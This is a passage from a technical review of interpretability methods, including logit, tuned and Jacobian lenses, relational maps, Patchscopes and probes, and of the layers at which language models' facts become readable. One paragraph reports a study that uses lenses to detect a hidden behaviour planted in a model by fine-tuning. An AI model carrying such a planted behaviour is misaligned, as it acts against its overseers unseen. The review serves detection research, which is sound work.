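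Across 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, they found maps that worked for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies did worst, possibly because there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread on the newer OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

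A map could match the model's answers without resembling the model's own computation. To test for this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted their maps to calculate how a subject's vector should change for GPT-J to name a different object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. On the relations they examined in detail, these edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's vector with that of a subject to which the new object really applies, such as a guitarist. The second premise therefore holds for capitals and many other relations, but not for all.

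They also turned the maps into an "attribute lens", which reads one chosen relation from any vector. From the same activations for "Bill Bradley was a", one map gave the sport he played and another gave his university. The prompt mentions neither relation, so the maps must have supplied them. In a harder test, prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before a third, unfinished statement. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time. A lens can therefore return a correct fact that the model is not about to output.

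### What the earlier layers contribute

The linear map does only part of the lookup, however. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was low. Earlier research that they build on suggests that MLPs in the first half of the network add facts about a subject to its vector. By that account, the vector at "Miles Davis" already contains "trumpet" among many other things, and the linear map only selects it.

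Rohweder and colleagues tested this idea with a lens that has no information about the relation. They averaged derivatives on the neutral prompt "{} is known for" over other entities of the same type as the subject, then recorded how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to each factual question. On OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of linear relational embeddings across 28 relations. The correct capital was among the lens's top five tokens for 42% of 24 countries, although the prompt did not concern capitals. How well a fact can be read linearly seems to depend largely on how prominent it already is in the subject's vector.

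They also tested the two parts of the relational maps, a constant and a part that depends on the country, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model knows both. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for only 12 of the 22. It still gave 12 when they replaced the country-dependent part with the corresponding part of the map for largest cities, but none when they left that part out. The constant apparently encodes the relation and the other part the country, much as in the invented scores above.

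This evidence has weaknesses. The main result is a correlation. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's layer and scale on the same subjects they scored. On two of the six other models they tested, the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than either version of their lens. Some apparent successes involve very little knowledge. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with the token "University", which counts as a match whatever university follows.

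Both studies examine the subject's position, whereas a tuned lens is usually used to read a fact at the last token, here "is". The lens can look up the capital there only after attention has brought information about France to that token, and this lookup stops mattering once the model itself has put "Paris" there. If attention brings "Paris" directly, the lookup becomes possible at the same layer where the model's answer appears, so the onset layer is accurate. If attention first brings a general representation of France, the lens may detect the fact too early, by as many layers as the model then needs to pick out the capital.

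### The reply from unlabelled text

The tuned lens could learn to look up what the model itself would say, even though its training uses ordinary text and no true answers, because the model's outputs act as labels. Whenever the training text mentions France and is about to name its capital, the model predicts "Paris", and training pushes the translator to produce "Paris" from whatever identifies France at that position.

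Training on general text limits which associations are worth learning, because each layer has one translator for every kind of text. The capital of France comes up much more often in that text than the chief executive of a medium-sized company. The reply is therefore most convincing for rare facts and for relations that linear maps fit poorly, and least convincing for capitals, the usual example. It is not conclusive even for chief executives, because Hernandez and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples, and a translator trained on tens of millions of tokens might learn a map that they missed.

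One check would be to train a second lens on text with every mention of France removed. If it still read "Paris" at layer 12, it could not have memorised the pairing of France with Paris, but it could still be applying a general map from countries to capitals that it learned from other countries.

### An average derivative instead of a trained map

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method developed at Anthropic to find which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later in the text. The method involves no training on the output.

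If a researcher adds a small vector δ to h(l) at position t, the last layer's vectors at t and all later positions shift slightly. For a small enough δ, each shift is a matrix times δ. That matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every entry of the last layer's vector with respect to every entry of h(l). The lens uses its average:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

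Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. The readout then has a familiar form:

JacobianLens( h(l) ) = softmax( U · Norm( J(l) · h(l) ) ).

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when J(l) is the identity matrix I. The final vector equals h(l) plus the later layers' updates, so at a single position its derivative with respect to h(l) is I plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens keeps only I, while the Jacobian lens also includes how the later updates typically change with h(l).

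Averaging the Jacobian over varied text matters for the objection. On the prompt "The capital of France is", strengthening the direction for France makes "Paris" more likely because the model is looking up a capital, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would include the lookup. In other contexts, the same direction may make "French", "Europe" or "France" itself more likely. The average keeps what these contexts have in common, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a general disposition to express a concept, as distinct from its use in one context. Hernandez and colleagues averaged within one relation, so their maps still include that relation.

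| Map | Source of its matrix | Constant term |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity matrix | none |
| Tuned lens | training to match the final output on general text | learned |
| Linear relational embedding | average derivative over examples of one relation | average remainder |
| Rohweder and colleagues' lens | average derivative over one type of entity, on a neutral prompt | none |
| Jacobian lens | average derivative over general text | none |

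A lens built by averaging can still act as a lookup. If mentions of France raise the probability of "Paris" across enough contexts, J(l) will include that association, and the neutral-prompt result for capitals suggests that such associations can be strong. But the procedure does not optimize the map to produce the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's output, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

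The estimate seems fairly stable. In their tests, ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives at finding intermediate concepts, and more prompts helped only modestly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, and each reading then requires a single matrix multiplication.

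### Three lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output, such as the planet Mars on the way to the answer "red". A lens recovered the concept at k if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for different values of k into one score, which equals 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

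The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and word associations, and substantially on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word associations and rhymes, where the next token at the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving each layer's position as a percentage of the network.

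| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | mostly noise | dominated by a learned constant | mostly noise |
| 38–58% | misses most unspoken steps | tends to give the final answer | begins to recover unspoken steps |
| 62–92% | begins to recover them | still tends to give the final answer | recovers them, increasingly in agreement with the logit lens |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

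For the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below 58% depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite this tendency to skip ahead. However, "Mars" sometimes appeared among the tuned lens's lower-ranked readings, so the trained map had not erased the intermediate step.

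Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens infers what *kind* of token is coming and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. This is somewhat different from the lookup in the objection. It is a guess, like answering "Paris" for every European capital. Changing the subject would expose such a guess but not a lookup, since a lens that turns "France" into "Paris" may also turn "Japan" into "Tokyo".

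In the first third of the network, the matrix of the tuned lens was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b(l), which is the same for every prompt. If a tuned lens predicts "Paris" that early, a general bias toward the word is therefore a more likely explanation than a stored fact about France.

The design of these comparisons favours the Jacobian lens, because the test requires a lens to find something other than the output, while the tuned lens is trained to predict the output. The test also counts a success at any layer, so it does not measure whether a lens gives the right onset layer. For a fact with no intermediate step, the test cannot show whether a lens that gives the answer at an early layer is reading it or computing it.

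### Swapping one concept for another

A lens could rank the right word first by using directions that play no part in the model's computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed activations along the lens's own directions. The matrix U · J(l) has one row for each token, and that row is the token's lens vector at layer l. For two tokens with lens vectors v₁ and v₂, they calculated the coordinates c of h along the two vectors, exchanged them, and wrote the result back:

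h′ = h + V · (swap(c) − c), where V has v₁ and v₂ as its columns.

Everything in the activation outside these two directions stays as it was.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Swapping the vectors for soccer and rugby made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the swapped-in item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

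Other directions encoding the same concept might produce this result as well as the lens directions do. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of at most 16 lens vectors, called the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but after they rescaled both parts to the same size, swaps using this component succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

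The experiment tests whether the model uses lens-readable directions when it reports a concept, but the concepts were items the model had just chosen, not facts it had learned. Prompts that require two facts come closer to testing learned facts. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the intermediate concept "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swaps along lens vectors gave the answer implied by the new concept in 60% of cases. Swapping only the J-space component of a separately estimated concept vector did so in 61%, and swapping only the rest of that vector did so in 28%.

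The objection could apply to these swaps too, because the lens vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer, which supports the view that "spider" is a real intermediate step in the computation.

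Single facts gave weaker results. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. But in a larger set of 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps put the expected answer first, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their lens vectors before the swap. Removing the ten most active lens directions, except those for tokens among the model's top ten outputs, also barely changed its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, though its scores on open trivia questions fell sharply. Simple recall may therefore not always pass through directions that the lens can read, so if the lens doesn't show "Paris", that is poor evidence that the model has not retrieved it.

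### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a reader has to connect. A list of top words also does not show how the concepts relate. For example, "France", "Italy" and "Paris" could appear together without showing which country has Paris as its capital.

Jacobian lens readings from roughly the first third of the network are largely uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack verbal content or whether the average derivative fails to capture it. An onset layer measured with the lens may therefore mark where the lens starts working rather than where the fact appears.

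Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's production models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments, although Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts. They do not determine when the structure they describe emerges during pretraining.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the same restrictions to single tokens and a limited range of layers. It also claims that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions. The published comparison doesn't support so strong a contrast with the Jacobian lens. On multi-step prompts, removing a direction from either of the other lenses still changed the output about half as much as removing the corresponding Jacobian lens direction.

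### Results on open models

A small reproduction on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, agrees with the comparison on Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied two lenses to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens first showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it highest from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used a single prompt, but anyone can repeat it.

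Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the lens could find the word that names a hidden behaviour planted in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning. When they decoded changes in the model's weights, the Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined the layers, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many of them. The results were mixed when they decoded changes in activations. They got better results with a refined version called the J++-lens, which averages the derivative separately over eight groups of activations and weights the groups. Its developers fitted the group weights on tasks with known intermediate steps, so labels influence the map, but eight numbers per layer can store very little factual information.

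A Jacobian lens depends on every layer after the one it reads, so a lens fitted to one version of a model may not work on another. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language models that yield to a majority, fitted a new lens for its Gemma model on 100 passages because the publicly available one came from the version before instruction tuning. A researcher comparing training checkpoints would need to refit the lens at each checkpoint or show that one lens works for all of them.

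In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used lens directions to study facts that Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, fails to state. For each of 25 facts, they framed the same falsehood in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth.

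In some of the failures, the lens still ranked the true answer highly in intermediate layers. Davide and Collovà took 25 such cases and removed the direction of the false word from layers 19 to 29. The model then gave the correct answer in 11. Removing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word, or the direction of the true word restored no correct answers. They also trained a probe for truth on 640 other prompts. It was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction restored no correct answers either.

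Davide and Collovà conclude that information can be decodable without controlling what the model writes. Their results are consistent with this, but the comparison is uneven because one direction represented a specific false word and the other represented truth in general. The false word also appeared in the prompt, so removing its direction may have only stopped the model from repeating it. The model could then give the true answer even if the lens's reading of that answer played no causal role. The directions came from "the Jacobian lens or plain unembedding", so the result does not show that the Jacobian correction was necessary. With only 25 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

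## The layers at which facts become readable

Gupta and colleagues give the most detailed account of the layers at which single facts first become readable, using tuned lenses on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used translators published by the tuned lens's developers, so the doubts about whether a trained lens computes answers itself also apply to their results.

### Common words come before facts

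To see what the lens shows before any fact appears, researchers cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens dominate the first-layer readings but make up only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first in only about 10% of first-layer readings, and almost none of those still ranked first at the output.

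Gupta and colleagues call the readings from early layers statistical guesses. These layers have had few attention steps to gather context, and earlier research places stored facts in the MLPs of the middle layers, so the best guess without that context or those facts is a common word.

The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens leading in the early layers. The paper attributes this to poor decoding. The rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a meaningless reading will usually be a rare token.

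They also checked whether the tuned lens creates the preference for common words. Averaged over many prompts, the lens gave tokens about the same probabilities as the final layer. They then retrained the lens so that "the" counted a thousand times less in the loss, but "the" was still the second most common early reading.

These checks don't establish that the *model* is guessing. A lens trained to match the model's output will tend to match its averages too, and a lens that can extract nothing from a vector does best by predicting common words. The early readings contain no information about France, and they would look much the same whether "the" came from the model or from the lens.

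### One-step recall

For facts, Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, which contains 9,218 facts with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The table gives average onset layers for the prompts that each model answered correctly. These averages seem to refer to rank 1, one of several rank thresholds the researchers plot. Both models have 32 layers.

| Model | One-token answers | First token of longer answers |
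|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | about layer 15 | about layer 25 |
| Llama-3-8B | about layer 20 | about layer 25 |

In ordinary text, by comparison, words such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 in both models, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

The first token of a multi-token answer such as "New York City" takes longer to become readable than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. But one-token and multi-token answers also involve different facts. Tokenizers tend to give a whole token to names that are common in text, and common names may be easier to recall or guess.

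A further test makes the planning explanation less certain. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to pick out wrong answers that were still attempts at the fact, such as "New York" for the capital of the USA. Among these, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers. The researchers suppose that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but if planning several tokens generally required more layers, longer wrong answers should have needed them too.

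### The same prompt without its subject

A correct reading at an early layer may have nothing to do with the subject. In Gupta and colleagues' sentiment classification experiment, Pythia-6.9B had to label sentences as "positive" or "negative" after four worked examples, and on average the lens favoured "positive" until the last layer. A positive sentence would therefore have a very early onset layer, even though the model might not yet have used anything in the sentence.

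"Paris" could lead for "The capital of France is" in the same way. The remedy is to run the prompt again with a neutral phrase in place of the subject, and to measure how much the subject adds at each layer:

S(l) measures, in bits, how much naming France in the prompt changes the log probability of "Paris" at layer l: S(l) = log₂ [ p(Paris at layer l, given "The capital of France is") / p(Paris at layer l, given "The capital of the country is") ].

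In the invented readings below, "Paris" ranks first for the France prompt at all four layers.

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" with "France" | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "Paris" with "the country" | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| S(l), in bits | 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

An onset layer based on rank would be 8 or earlier. The onset layer is 16 if "France" must make "Paris" at least twice as likely (one bit) than the neutral phrase does. The neutral phrase can itself favour some answers, so an average over many other countries is a safer baseline. Either comparison can help identify a guess, but can't show whether the lens itself looked up the answer.

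In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a similar comparison into their data. They studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a query if the model still gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is", which would suggest it was guessing a popular answer, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which would suggest a direct association between the song and Ono. This removed roughly 8,000 to 12,000 of 82,020 queries, depending on the model. The filter uses only final outputs, so it does not rule out a reading at an intermediate layer that is correct by luck.

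### Two-step recall

The Imagine query requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. If the model retrieves them in that order, Lennon, the bridge entity, should become readable at an earlier layer than Ono.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Yang and colleagues (2024) with early evidence that models internally identify the bridge entity in prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is the singer, Stevie Wonder. The evidence for the second step, in which the model uses the singer's identity to recall his mother, was weaker.

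Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, to look for both entities in six models. The researcher copies an activation into a second prompt, which lists several names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder. The model then continues the text and may write "John Lennon" if the activation encodes Lennon. The model's own layers decode the activation, whereas a lens uses a fixed map.

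They used a lenient threshold, counting an entity as found at a layer if any of three sampled continuations named it when the activation was inserted at any layer of the second prompt. The table gives the average layer at which they first found each entity, for queries that the model answered correctly. Its last column comes from a different method, which projects what each MLP adds at the token "is" onto the vocabulary and records the first layer where the answer's first token ranks highest.

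| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at "Imagine" | Bridge entity, at "is" | Answer, at "is" | Answer leads in an MLP update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

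In every model, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first step, the result then moves to the last token, and later layers resolve the second step. Other tests, including blocking attention between the two positions, placed the transfer mostly in the middle layers.

The order is less clear at "is" itself. In Llama-2-13B and both Llama-3 models, the answer appeared there at an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity. The averages cover different queries, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "is" in only 34% to 46% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. They don't show that the answer came first on any particular prompt. Still, someone who reads only the last token may not always see Lennon before Ono.

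The early layers reported for the bridge entity also need some caution. Suppose the vector at "Imagine" encodes only the song and the word "performer". If a researcher copies it into an early layer of the second prompt, the later layers of that prompt could still retrieve "John Lennon". Patchscopes would then place the first step at too early a layer, much as a tuned lens can compute an answer that the model has not yet reached.

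In Llama-2-13B, the logit lens would first detect the bridge entity at a much later layer than Patchscopes does. Patchscopes could often decode the entity from early layers at "Imagine". From later layers, it succeeded almost only when the researchers inserted the activation after the second prompt's final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does.

Biran and colleagues also examined queries that a model answered incorrectly even though it could answer each step separately. They suggest that the bridge entity sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second step. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in these failures, most clearly in Llama-3-8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

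Stronger support comes from copying a later activation back into an earlier layer of the same prompt, which gives the model more layers to finish its computation. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the prompts the model had originally gotten wrong. A prompt counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, so a few of these may be luck.

### Two facts and a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). In one of their tasks, the model has to give the sum of two elements' atomic numbers. For tungsten and carbon, it has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them to get 80.

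The models had to answer without writing out any steps, but the prompt contained filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Filler raised accuracy from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. It also gave the researchers more positions to search for the intermediate numbers.

They applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked whether the highest-ranked number was the right one. They ignored words and punctuation, so this test is easier than requiring the right number to rank first in the whole vocabulary. The table shows where each number was most readable in DeepSeek V3, for the 244 questions it answered correctly out of 1,000 with ten dots.

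| Number | Best layer | Position | Questions where it ranked first among numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 50 | label before the dots | 79% |
| Second atomic number | 51 | one of the dots | 58% |
| Sum | 59 | where the answer begins | 88% |

A Jacobian lens picked out the same three layers and positions, with rates within two percentage points. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of lens, at least for this model and task.

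These are the layers where readability peaks, and the numbers may first have become readable well before layer 50. The order of the peaks is also partly inevitable, because the sum is the model's output and so should be most readable just before the output at layer 60.

Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from the filler positions across the upper half of the network. In DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the top two numbers for 22% of correct answers but only 2% of wrong ones. The top two were both atomic numbers for 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, probably because the sum less often took one of those places when the answer was wrong.

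The model therefore seems to have retrieved both facts and failed to add them. If it had computed the sum and then lost it, the sum should have been readable more often.

On other questions, some errors probably began at an earlier step, when the model failed to retrieve a fact. When asked for the last letter of a state's or country's capital, DeepSeek V3 had the capital among its top two readings in 58% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57% and 42%.

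### Answers that become readable and then disappear

A correct answer can also be readable at an intermediate layer and then be replaced by a wrong one in later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts that began with correct or incorrect worked examples and decoded predictions from intermediate layers. In early layers, the models behaved similarly with both kinds of examples. Their behavior diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with the incorrect examples fell progressively, an effect they call overthinking.

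"Overthinking the Truth" traced part of the overthinking to attention heads (the units that make up an attention step) in late layers that copy false information from the examples. Removing these heads reduced overthinking, so the later layers contribute to the loss of accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend the overthinking result to BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens is unreliable. Overthinking is therefore less likely to be limited to models on which the logit lens works well. But the tuned lens is trained on ordinary text, which seldom contains a series of deliberately false examples, so it may predict the model's usual answer to the question even when the model is about to copy a false pattern.

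The true answer may also disappear because the model has used it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose worked examples are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so that the expected answer to 3 + 3 is 7. It found that the model breaks the task into two steps and uses the result of the first in the second, and it argues that models handle false demonstrations in a similar way. On that account, if "6" is readable first and "7" later, the 6 is an intermediate result, like Lennon in the Imagine query.

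*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about suppression, though it studies letter counting, where the model has to work out the answer from a word's spelling rather than recall a fact. It tests Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3, yet linear probes trained to recover the count from the word's last token were more than 80% accurate at most layers.

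Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's eventual answer. The difference grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points. They conclude that late components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

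The lens results don't establish this. All the prompts ended in a wrong answer, so the final gap had to be positive. The gap would also grow if the lens had favored neither answer until then, because a rising probability for "1" is enough to widen it. Datta and colleagues do not report that the lens ever ranked the correct count first. Their evidence that the model encoded the correct count comes from the probes, which were less accurate at the prompt's last token, where the model makes its prediction.

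The onset layer and the prediction depth differ when the model's leading answer changes in a late layer. Suppose a 32-layer model sees "The capital of France is" after several correct examples, and "Paris" leads from layer 14 to the end. Both measures are 14. If the examples are false instead, "Paris" might lead from layer 14 to layer 22 and "Berlin" from layer 23 onward. The onset layer is still 14, but the prediction depth is 23 and the model answers "Berlin". The onset layer alone can't distinguish the two runs, and the prediction depth alone doesn't show that "Paris" was ever readable in the second.

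Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements for correct answers using the last layer at which a token crossed each rank threshold and found qualitatively similar results. This check does not cover suppressed answers, because their main analysis excludes every prompt that the model answers incorrectly.

### Comparing onset layers across studies

Gupta and colleagues and Biran and colleagues both measured Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which makes it possible to compare their methods on the same models.

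| Facts | Method | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one-token answer | tuned lens | 15 | 20 |
| One step, first token of a longer answer | tuned lens | 25 | 25 |
| Two steps | Patchscopes | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Two steps | projection of MLP updates | 20.5 | 27.8 |

The Patchscopes figures for two-step queries are the lowest in both columns, although two-step queries should take at least as many layers as one-step queries. The two studies used different facts, which may explain some of the gap. But the last two rows cover the same queries and still differ by 6 layers in one model and 14 in the other, although the projection found the answer in far fewer of those queries. The choice of method can therefore affect the measured layer more than the number of facts the model has to recall.

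Within a single method, results from different models can agree better when layers are expressed as a share of the network's depth. Biran and colleagues' average layer for the answer ranges from 13.5 to 30.7, but in all six models it falls between 37% and 51% of depth. This agreement does not extend to the tuned lens, where one-token answers appear at 47% of depth in Pythia-6.9B and 62% in Llama-3-8B.

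The order in which information becomes readable is more consistent than the layer numbers. Common words become the top prediction before content words do, the bridge entity appears at its own position before the answer appears at the last token, and the later tokens of a name need fewer layers than the first token. Each pattern holds in at least two models.

Much less is known about how onset layers vary between relations. Gupta and colleagues group their facts by the length of the answer, and Biran and colleagues give one average per model over all their relations. A country's capital and a person's spouse could become readable at quite different layers, and neither set of averages would show it. Hernandez and colleagues found that relations differ widely in how well a linear map can decode them, so their onset layers probably differ too.

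## Trained probes and knowledge the model does not express

A lens finds a fact only if it can turn an activation into a high score for the answer's token. A trained probe can use any pattern in the activations that correlates with the researcher's labels, so it can find facts that neither a lens nor the model's output shows. But a probe can also succeed by learning the facts from the labels, and then its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

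### Training a probe for a fact

Take the question of which continent a country is in. A linear probe starts from the vector h that the model produces at some layer for a prompt about the country, and computes

p = softmax( W · h + b ),

where W has one row for each continent. The model stays frozen. The researcher records h for many prompts, labels each prompt with the correct continent, and adjusts W and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probability. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy on new examples changes with depth, and a threshold for that accuracy gives an onset layer.

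If prompts about France appear in both the training and the test data, a probe that predicts continents can succeed by detecting France and outputting the "Europe" label it learned in training, so the researcher has to split the data by country and not only by prompt. This split does not work for a probe with one class per capital, because holding out France leaves no training examples for "Paris".

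Many researchers train a probe for truth instead. It takes the vector at the end of a full statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and outputs a probability that the statement is true. Statements about any relation can be true or false, so a researcher can train the probe on statements about animals and chemical elements and test it on capitals. This test is stricter than holding out countries, since the probe can't rely on patterns that apply only to capitals, such as the tendency of capitals to be large cities.

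The false statements have to be plausible, or the probe may only learn to detect nonsense. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier dataset for sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Facts can also leak from the training set to the test set in reverse, because "Ann is married to Bob" implies that Bob is married to Ann. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that no subject of a training question about marriage was the answer to a test question, or the other way round.

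### Control tasks and selectivity

The vector at "France" identifies the country from the earliest layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input, a large enough probe can learn any labelling of that input, given enough examples. They propose measuring this ability with a control task, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

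They tested the idea on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer helped limit this. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most common way to restrain probes.

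Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer.

The same thing could happen with facts. In the invented results below, a probe predicts the continents of 150 countries. Each country appears in several prompts in both the training and the test data. For the control, the researcher gives each country a random continent.

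| Layer | Real continents | Random continents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| 12 | 97 | 75 | 22 |
| 20 | 97 | 58 | 39 |

With a threshold of 90% accuracy, the onset layer is 4 or earlier. If the researcher also requires 20 points of selectivity, it is between 5 and 12. The later estimate isn't necessarily right, because layer 4 may encode both the country's name and its continent. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have reached its accuracy without using the continent.

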